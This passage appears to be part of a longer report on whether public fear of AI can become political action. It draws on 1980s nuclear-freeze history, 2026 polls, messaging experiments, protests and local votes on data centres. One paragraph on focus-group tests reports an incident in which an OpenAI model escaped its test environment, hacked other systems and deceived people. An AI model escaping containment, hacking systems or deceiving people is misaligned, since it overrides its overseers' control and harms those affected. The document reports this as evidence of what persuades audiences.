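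Timing is the biggest problem for Wittner's account. The largest protests took place between 1981 and 1983, when the negotiations failed, and NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* notes that most visible protest had died down long before the treaty. By the time it was signed, Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader. Wittner replies that Gorbachev was a convert to the disarmament movement and often took its advice. Physics Today's *Unarmed Forces*, a review of a book by Matthew Evangelista, finds the book's argument that international movements influenced Soviet policy powerful. But Gorbachev also had an obvious interest in pleasing Western activists, so the private Politburo notes are better evidence than his public tributes to them.

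Officials' memories also can't establish whether protest changed policy. Meyer warns that leaders rarely admit to giving way to protesters, especially on national security, and prefers to look for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protesters. The zero option is a good candidate. Congress's decision to fund only 50 of the 200 long-range MX missiles the administration wanted is perhaps another, although Congress may also have objected to the cost.

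Freeman, in *Dreams for a Decade*, combines the two accounts, arguing that activists and leaders who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons shifted the superpowers from limiting their arsenals to reducing them. Critics think the book exaggerates the activists' part. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, one group raised money for antinuclear candidates but spent much of it on overheads, and none of the candidates who won had been in a close race.

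Most likely, protest helped bring about a proposal that its proponents did not expect to carry out, and made it hard to withdraw. Gorbachev's acceptance turned it into a treaty. Before that, even the biggest demonstrations in Europe had not kept the missiles out. HELP's third premise, that governments answer public demand, therefore holds only in part. Reagan responded with negotiating positions and speeches but never negotiated the freeze. In 1984 he beat an opponent who supported the freeze, even though about seven in ten Americans also supported it.

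### Why the protests faded

The freeze movement was already shrinking before the INF Treaty. Wittner attributes this to its defeat in the US Senate, Reagan's re-election and a sharp fall in media coverage after 1983. The treaty removed the missiles that Europeans had protested against, but few of the world's nuclear weapons. A resolution before the Ohio Senate in 1983 put the combined American and Soviet arsenal at more than 50,000 weapons.

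Meyer argues that people stop protesting when governments seem able to manage the problem, whether or not they have solved it. A government that responds to a movement therefore makes it harder for the movement to continue. Meyer doubts that fatigue alone explains the decline. Much the same happened at the start of the long lull in activism that Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy*, dates from 1963 to 1980. Fatalism doesn't explain this pattern well, because people stopped protesting when the outlook seemed to be improving. The experiment in which good news about carbon emissions left people less motivated than bad news did is consistent with this.

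The lull after the Cold War has lasted much longer. Activists still had some success at first, and in 1992 Congress passed a law that paused American nuclear tests. But Wittner argues that as public pressure weakened, governments felt freer to return to their earlier policies. India and Pakistan became nuclear powers, the US Senate rejected a complete test ban, and the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences.

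By Meyer's figure, about 12,000 nuclear weapons remain in at least nine countries. The FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) found that the American public did not see reducing them as a pressing issue. In *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, Lytle and Karl surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and found that most did not think about the risk at all. When activists marched to a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 2023, Meyer could see only a couple of dozen people in the photographs, even though a hit film about the inventor of the bomb was in cinemas. Yet *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026) warns that nuclear threats may be as high as at any time since the worst years of the Cold War.

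### What helped fear become action

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave people real destruction to picture. Most Americans in the 1980s described nuclear war in abstract terms, but activists had more concrete images of it, such as burning buildings and dismembered bodies. The Japanese petition suggests that memories of the bombings can be powerful when a new accident revives them. But people could remember the bombings just as well in 1975 as in 1982, so memory doesn't explain why protest came in waves.

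Changes in policy explain the timing better. Meyer finds that movements grow when governments announce new weapons or abandon arms control, and when experts who are losing an argument inside government appeal to the public. The National Academies attribute the nuclear freeze movement's rapid spread partly to the Reagan administration's early talk of fighting and surviving a nuclear war. Protesters knew which governments were responsible and, in Europe, roughly when the missiles would arrive, but people have no such deadline when a danger grows without an announced decision.

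The National Academies also credit the "simple, direct language" of the freeze proposal. The demand was short enough to fit on a placard, and people who disagreed about nearly everything else could support it. It also required no personal sacrifice from them. Unlike a carbon tax, which costs voters money, a freeze was expected to save money, and members of the Ohio Senate argued over whether the savings should go to taxpayers or to creating jobs. Because the demand applied to both superpowers, Americans could support it without trusting the Soviet Union.

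But politicians can also easily answer a simple demand with words alone. When Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, he told the protesters, "I'm with you," while he was still trying to defeat the freeze in Congress.

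## What the public believes about AI and whom it trusts

In 1983 about seven in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted a nuclear freeze. In the summer of 2026, 68% told the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some may expect AI to make life worse, some may fear that it will kill everyone, and others may distrust AI companies. Pollsters have measured these beliefs fairly well but have rarely asked whether people think anyone can control the technology.

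### Pessimism about AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed nearly the same group of people twice in 2026. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes the first survey, of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the second, of 1,320 people between 16 June and 19 July, and gives the wording of the questions.

| | February–March | June–July |
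|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over the next 10 years | 17% | 18% |
| Expect a negative impact | 42% | 39% |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

The changes in the first three rows could easily be due to chance, but the change in the last row could not. People became much more hostile to the most visible part of the AI industry without becoming more pessimistic about AI itself. Local worries, such as electricity bills, may explain this better than expectations about the technology.

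Pessimists were more likely to want stricter rules, but many optimists wanted them too. In the first survey, 83% of people who expected a very negative impact said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one.

Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative than positive* (2026) reports similar results from a 17–23 February survey about the next 20 years. Of those surveyed, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative impact and 23% a positive one.

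Results vary more when polls offer different answers. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said that AI does more harm than good, 9% said more good than harm, and 52% said equal amounts. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac lists no middle answer, so many people who would have answered "equal amounts" to Gallup probably had to choose a side.

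Gallup's figure of 39% was up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Pessimism is the best measured of these beliefs. Annenberg and Pew independently got nearly the same result, and people's answers in Annenberg's two surveys correlated at 0.64, so most of them were not guessing.

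### Slowing down, stopping and disliking success

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said it was developing too fast. The share who want it to stop depends on the options offered. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47% preferred to slow development and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

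Other wordings make the public look more radical or more relaxed. When the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans whether they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, with no stated downside, 58% said they would. But the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. A person can hold both views, since someone who is glad that AI exists may still want it to go no further.

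Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, points out that many people in the Blue Rose poll also rejected the futures that AI companies present as success. Of those polled, 65% were put off by a world without work, and 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI. Someone can expect the companies to avoid every disaster and still dislike the result, so this objection is different from pessimism about catastrophe, and safety rules alone would not resolve it.

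### Fear of extinction

The share of the public who say AI will wipe out humanity ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the poll. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers a YouGov survey from late 2025. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which Public First ran online on 13–15 September 2026.

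| Reported in | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Android Central | It is somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
| The Express Tribune | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

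Differences in wording could explain much of this spread. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might reasonably be concerned about it and call the risk moderate, yet deny that it is likely. That does not explain the gap between the first two rows, since both surveys asked what was likely. That gap may exist because "destroy humanity" sounds less final than "extinction", and because registered voters differ from other adults.

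The 63% in the Politico poll includes 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain". They may have been expressing general dislike of AI or thinking of a very distant future. Some may be fatalists, but the question doesn't separate them from other pessimists.

Fear that AI will end humanity is also becoming partisan in the United States. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. Now 61% of liberals are, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, at 44%. In the September survey behind YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A majority of each party still told Annenberg that the government had regulated AI too little,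 but that agreement may not last if the gap in concern keeps widening.

### Distrust of companies and of government

Few Americans trust the companies that make or use AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, and 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 76% in an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March 2026, said companies were not open enough about how they use AI.

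People can distrust AI leaders and still think their warnings are sincere. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. Someone might believe a chief executive's warning and distrust him more because he is building the technology anyway.

Distrust of government is harder to read from the polls, because people who generally trust the government can still say it has done too little to regulate AI. NBC News asked about trust more directly in a survey of 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March. The Washington Times (2026) reports that these voters did not trust either party to deal adequately with the problems AI will create. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News survey in which eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach,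 but there was little agreement about who should regulate AI. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) compared 25 countries, and included interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. More people were concerned than excited about the use of AI, and more trusted their own country or the European Union to regulate it than trusted the United States or China. Most large AI companies are American or Chinese, which means many people have more trust in regulators with less power over the developers.

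### Powerlessness

Annenberg's questions on AI don't cover whether people think anyone can steer the technology, or whether they think they could influence a government that tried. In the YouGov survey from late 2025, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. This belief need not be fatalistic, because someone may expect to lose control of such a machine and still think that a law could keep companies from building it.

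*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It analyses an older survey of 1,099 American adults, carried out between May and July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave an average of 4.8 to the statement that governments have the power to enforce regulations on AI development effectively, but their trust in governments averaged only 3.1. The typical respondent therefore had little trust in government but was not fatalistic about its ability to control AI. AI has advanced enormously since then, and people may have changed their minds.

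### How high AI ranks

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public broadly favours strong rules for AI but ranks the issue low when comparing it with others. This low priority weakens HELP's third premise, that governments respond to public demand.

The Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups of people who might campaign on AI, ran one of the largest surveys of public attitudes to AI in 2025. It covered 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and AI ranked low among their concerns, according to *On the Razor's Edge* (Pascal, 2025), a summary written by ChatGPT. The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* nevertheless describes AI as close to becoming a major public concern, because people said it would worsen almost everything they care about.

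Seismic has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. A voter who ranks jobs first and thinks AI threatens jobs may never put "AI" on a list of problems. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. A politician could win such a voter by promising to protect jobs from AI, but the resulting law might do nothing about catastrophic risk.

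By mid-2026 AI was still a low priority for American voters. In The Argument's survey, 6% named it as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, while only about 2% thought extinction likely and named AI. So roughly one in 13 of the people who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else, but these figures are small enough that rounding could explain the difference. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

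Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger from AI will remain theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. This fits the 1980s, when Americans thought nuclear war was quite possible but seldom worried about it. Fatalism would produce the same result, since people who think a catastrophe is inevitable have little reason to ask politicians to prevent it. The Argument's figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

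Public First's survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries gives a very different impression. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. But people who worry about AI over the next five years may not base their vote on it now, and respondents could probably choose more than two concerns.

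Direct questions about urgency produce even higher figures. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey in which 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The question did not involve a trade-off. AI may well have become more salient since 2025, but we can't tell how much from these surveys because each used a different question.

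Voters who care about AI also have no obvious party to support. Annenberg asked how Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled eight policy areas compared with President Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, more than on any other issue. The political scientist Matt Levendusky sees an opportunity for whichever party can convince the public that its approach is right.

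### Does distrust make people want rules?

HELP's second premise is that distrust of developers creates demand for outside rules. Bullock and colleagues tested this for AI with the 2023 survey. They measured support for slowing AI by averaging three answers about public campaigns and government regulation to slow development. Their measure of support for bans combined three more drastic proposals: a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train it, and a global ban on developing sentient AI.

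They then estimated how strongly each kind of trust predicted support, holding constant the other kinds of trust, age, sex, politics and several other factors. A second analysis also held constant perceived risk, measured by averaging answers about extinction and about harm to oneself, other Americans and future generations. In the table, 0.23 means that people one standard deviation higher in that belief were 0.23 standard deviations higher in support.

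| | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, same perceived risk | Bans | Bans, same perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (three questions) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

People who distrusted the companies were more willing to slow AI down, as HELP predicts. After accounting for perceived risk, that link shrinks by about half, and the remaining link between distrust and support for bans (0.05) could be due to chance. Distrust of the companies may lead people to see AI as more dangerous and therefore want bans, or seeing AI as dangerous may lead people to distrust whoever builds it. A survey taken once can't show which comes first.

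Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI and for bans. Adding it to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI and from 20% to 46% for bans. This supports HELP's first premise, that people act only on dangers they take seriously, if favouring a ban in a poll counts as acting.

Only one of the three questions about government asked how far people trusted it. The other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules, which is closer to collective efficacy than to trust. When Bullock and colleagues reran the analysis with the trust question alone, the figure for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09, or from 0.16 to 0.08 with perceived risk held constant. For bans, the new figure was 0.09, or 0.08 with perceived risk held constant. All four new figures are small, though still larger than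 chance would usually produce. A single question is also a noisier measure than three, which would weaken the link somewhat even if all three measured the same thing. Still, much of the apparent effect of trust probably comes from the belief that regulation can work.

Without adjustments, the relationship is reversed, and people who trusted the government more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20). This is because they also tended to trust AI companies (0.68) and AI systems (0.62), and people who trust those see less need to slow or ban AI. In the analysis with the single trust question, someone one standard deviation above average in all three kinds of trust would be about half a standard deviation less supportive of slowing AI, whereas someone above average only in trust in government would be slightly more supportive.

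People who trust nobody tend to want AI slowed down, and people who trust the government but not the companies want this slightly more. This resembles an older finding, from surveys across many countries, that demand for government control is linked much more strongly to distrust of companies than to distrust of civil servants.

A newer survey found no clear link between support for regulating AI in general and trust in either government or technology firms. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that "AI requires regulation" was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. People who thought AI riskier agreed more, as did those who knew more about it. Left-right ideology, like trust, made no clear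 difference.

The two studies may disagree because they asked about different things. Someone who trusts the companies can agree that AI needs some regulation but object to slowing it down or banning parts of it. Trust might affect how strict people want the rules to be more than whether they want any. The studies also covered different countries, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether people thought governments were able to regulate AI, a belief that seems to explain much of the American results.

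*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned regulation was adequate, and also on their politics.

Trust does seem to affect whom people want as the regulator. Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of imaginary proposals with randomly chosen features. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They preferred rules written by governments to those written by technology firms by only about three points. The preference for governments was stronger among people who trusted their government and weaker among those who trusted technology firms. In Brazil, people slightly preferred rules written by the firms.

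## How people respond to warnings about AI

Experiments can show how a warning about AI affects the people who hear it, whereas polls show only how many people already fear AI. The experiments need to measure fear, support for a rule and action separately, because a warning may increase one without the others.

### Three articles about catastrophe

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student named Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a comparison group and three groups that each read a different article about AI. All three articles explained that future systems might cause a catastrophe because people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

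| What the survey measured | Article with the largest effect | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| How great people think the risk is | Fearful | It frightened readers, although they found it less credible |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Hopeful, but the differences between articles could be chance | Readers thought regulation would work and found the article more credible |
| Support for a six-month pause in AI development | Fearful | Fear raised support and hope lowered it |
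| Plans to read or talk about the risks | Fearful and hopeful, with small effects | Strong feelings of either kind |

Nine percent of people who read the fearful article called the risk extremely high, versus 2% of the comparison group. All three articles, including the fearful one, increased support for a regulator.

The results for the regulator and the pause may differ because a regulator is worth having only if it works, while a pause appeals to anyone who is afraid of the next model. This fits the health experiments, in which frightening messages worked much better when people read that the recommended action was effective. But the reasons in the table are less certain than the effects, because the experiment randomly assigned the articles people read, not the emotions they felt. It also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may have caused the effects. Johanna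 tested many things without firm hypotheses, and so asks readers to be cautious.

### Ranking messages and measuring action

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that warnings of extinction do not mobilise the general public because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect an unprecedented event with their own lives. To find out what works better, the researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

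The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times. A message gained a point each time someone picked it as the most compelling and lost one each time someone picked it as the least.

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Extinction ranked last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The ranking is somewhat uncertain because three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. For example, one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been zero.

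MaxDiff measures relative appeal, so one theme must come last even if all six are persuasive. Suppose a message about jobs would get 30 of 100 readers to sign a petition, and one about extinction would get 25. Extinction could come last in the ranking despite working almost as well. Jobs could also come first even if no message would get anyone to sign. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

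The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last, but Seismic has an interest in showing that some messages can mobilise people.

A British trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the arguments' scores on the lab's index of willingness to act: environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which arguments led people to sign.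 If each person read one argument, about 315 people read each, and the signature rates for two arguments would have to differ by about seven percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

The two studies have different results on jobs, but the American one did not include the environment among its themes. The best-supported result is that extinction came last in both countries and by both methods. The message that makes AI seem most threatening is not necessarily the one most likely to move people to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

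Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in the British trial, ahead of fear and anxiety, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). The Norwegian survey about climate change found the same, but neither study randomly assigned emotions. Averages can also hide differences between audiences. *UK Compass* divides the British public into six groups by how they think and feel about AI, and finds that these groups predict responses to messages more reliably than any single demographic. The environmental result also warrants caution because Social Change Lab's funders, listed in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, include the Climate Emergency Fund, which also pays for campaigns against data centres.

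Studies that measure only opinions may miss what leads to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people in Britain discussed a real petition with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign it. In the first study, these conversations made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not reliably win the most signatures. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform, so the finding may not carry over to warnings about AI, but it is a good reason to count signatures as well as opinions.

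### Disbelief or fatalism?

Warnings of extinction could score badly because people don't believe them, or because people believe them but think nothing can be done. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* favours the second explanation, arguing that the prospect of a disaster that kills everyone makes people feel powerless. Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest instead that people don't believe the warnings.

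In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), Americans recorded their reactions to scripts about AI as they listened. The July script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them. The August script differed in other ways too, and focus groups are small, so this is only suggestive evidence that actual events persuade people better than experts do.

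Moving the date of a predicted harm closer seems to have much less effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which some Americans read that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, while others read 2030 or 2060. Those given the earliest date were not measurably more alarmed.

People in the first round of focus groups supported six safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch". People may want such rules because of present harms, so campaigners may not need to convince everyone that AI could cause extinction to win support for a law that would reduce that risk. Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

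Raising people's estimates of the danger does not necessarily make them fatalists. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked how likely AI was to kill or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose from wide bands, which exaggerates the change in the median, and the average rose by only six percentage points. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

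The question assumed that nobody would intervene, so it measured pessimism, not fatalism. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. People who had become fatalistic would have had little reason to want that. But the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, there was no comparison group, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than acting on it.

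Some people who expect the world to end want to ignore the dangers that could end it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a study in which people's beliefs about how the world will end predicted whether they wanted to prevent or ignore dangers such as climate change and AI. Confidence in those who might solve the problem may also matter. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) reports experiments in which hope explained more of the effect of messages about scientific agreement on AI among people who thought scientists could work together effectively. The experiments measured support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness, not whether people wanted to restrain AI companies.

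### Whether extinction distracts from other harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits (Neuroscience News, *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*).

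In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. This is strong evidence that a single warning about catastrophe doesn't make people forget immediate harms. The experiments could not measure the effect of years of such headlines.

Experiments that show people headlines also leave open whether concern about extinction distracts institutions from other harms. Although a person can easily worry about two things at once, parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Comparing budgets and hearings before and after extinction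 became a prominent topic could test whether this happens.

### Marches and petitions

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, marched through London in February 2026 with a new group called Pull the Plug. About 300 people walked past the offices of companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. It was the largest AI protest Britain had seen. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people.

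Few of the marchers Transformer describes had come mainly because of the risk of extinction. Illustrators said AI companies were taking their work, others talked about water and data centres, and one speaker hardly mentioned AI and attacked corporate power instead. The crowd shouted that it did not trust technology companies with jobs, data or children. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) reports that people discussed their fears, hopes and possible safeguards over a hot meal afterwards. Marchers with very different worries could share a distrust of the companies, which is roughly what HELP predicts. But the march did not produce a rule, and Pull the Plug's main demand was for citizens' assemblies with binding powers, which might or might not choose to limit dangerous AI.

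*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the 300 PauseAI marchers in London with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where more than 1,800 people signed against a data centre and the project ended. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching on a cold day. The petitioners also had a much easier goal than PauseAI, since they needed to stop one building rather than an industry.

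People can also use petitions to defend laws. MacKenzie reports in *Voters warn Trahan don't let Big Tech wipe out AI safeguards* that more than 3,800 Massachusetts voters signed a petition urging their representative in Congress, Lori Trahan, not to cosponsor a bill banning state AI laws. State politicians defended their laws partly as protection for children. But the ban could also eliminate state rules against catastrophe, so people who signed for their children's sake may have helped keep such rules possible.

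### The votes on data centres

The most successful public action against the AI industry has been local. In 2026, up to 13 November, Americans voted on 47 ballot measures about data centres, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) adds that Democrats who had promised to rein in data centres won races for Congress and governor, though they may have won for other reasons.

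Voters who opposed data centers mostly acted on local concerns rather than to prevent extinction. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among their concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution.

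Data centres also give angry people something to do. Each one needs planning permission, water and a grid connection, so opponents can lobby officials and attend meetings. In Seattle, residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium. A successful campaign in the Dutch town of Zeewolde shows how distrust can help. Officials had negotiated with Meta for two years and kept the company's name secret. The council approved the data centre in December 2021 despite protests, but voters then gave an opposition party a majority, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land, and Meta abandoned the project by July 2022. People had someone to blame and could vote out the politicians responsible, the combination Gamson thought would mobilise them.

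It is much less clear that such victories make a catastrophe less likely. A company that loses one site can build on another. It can also address the protesters' complaints by paying for its own power or using less water, without making its AI any safer. In Uruguay, Google went ahead with a data centre after agreeing to make it smaller and cool it without water. Many Americans would accept a similar bargain. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose standards for them instead.

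The measures also suggest that towns are thinking about land and electricity. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a vote for 8 December on a 180-day pause covering data centres of 2,500 square feet or more, about the size of a large house. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the ballot question was whether the city could issue up to $55 billion in bonds for two data centre projects, not whether anyone could build them.

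Still, if enough towns refuse data centers, the industry might slow down, because training the most advanced models requires enormous ones. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. But a delay makes people safer only if someone uses the time to make AI safer or to pass better rules, and companies might move to countries with weaker regulators.

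Some campaigners hope that fights over everyday harms will lead to broader laws. Their best example is the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner attributed partly to online content. The campaign that followed contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the material she saw. A law on AI companions for children might likewise establish testing and incident reports that later help against catastrophic risks. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which makes this argument, concedes that the overlap between child-safety measures and protection against catastrophe is its least proven claim. A child-safety law could just as easily set age limits without regulating the most powerful models.

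### The dispute over alarm

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Erik Hoel recommends that AI safety campaigners copy the climate movement's "panic, lobbying, and outrage". The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made the best-known recent case for panic in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026). He writes that he trusted the sceptics for years and then checked their predictions. He found that 25 of 26 predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron had turned out wrong, while Daniel Kokotajlo had correctly predicted in 2021 that AI agents would browse the web on their own by 2026. Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills most of humanity in 2030.

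Kokotajlo's forecasting record is a good reason to take him seriously, but Bregman's argument proves less than it seems to. One critic and one forecaster can't represent everyone on each side, and someone who correctly predicted that AI would become more capable could still be wrong that it will kill people.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the public has learned to panic about AI from the industry. In September 2026 a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which set off weeks of alarm. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that few people questioned where such claims come from. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions no one else can understand, and that the danger is part of the myth. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly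 objects to the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its makers can keep people safe from it.

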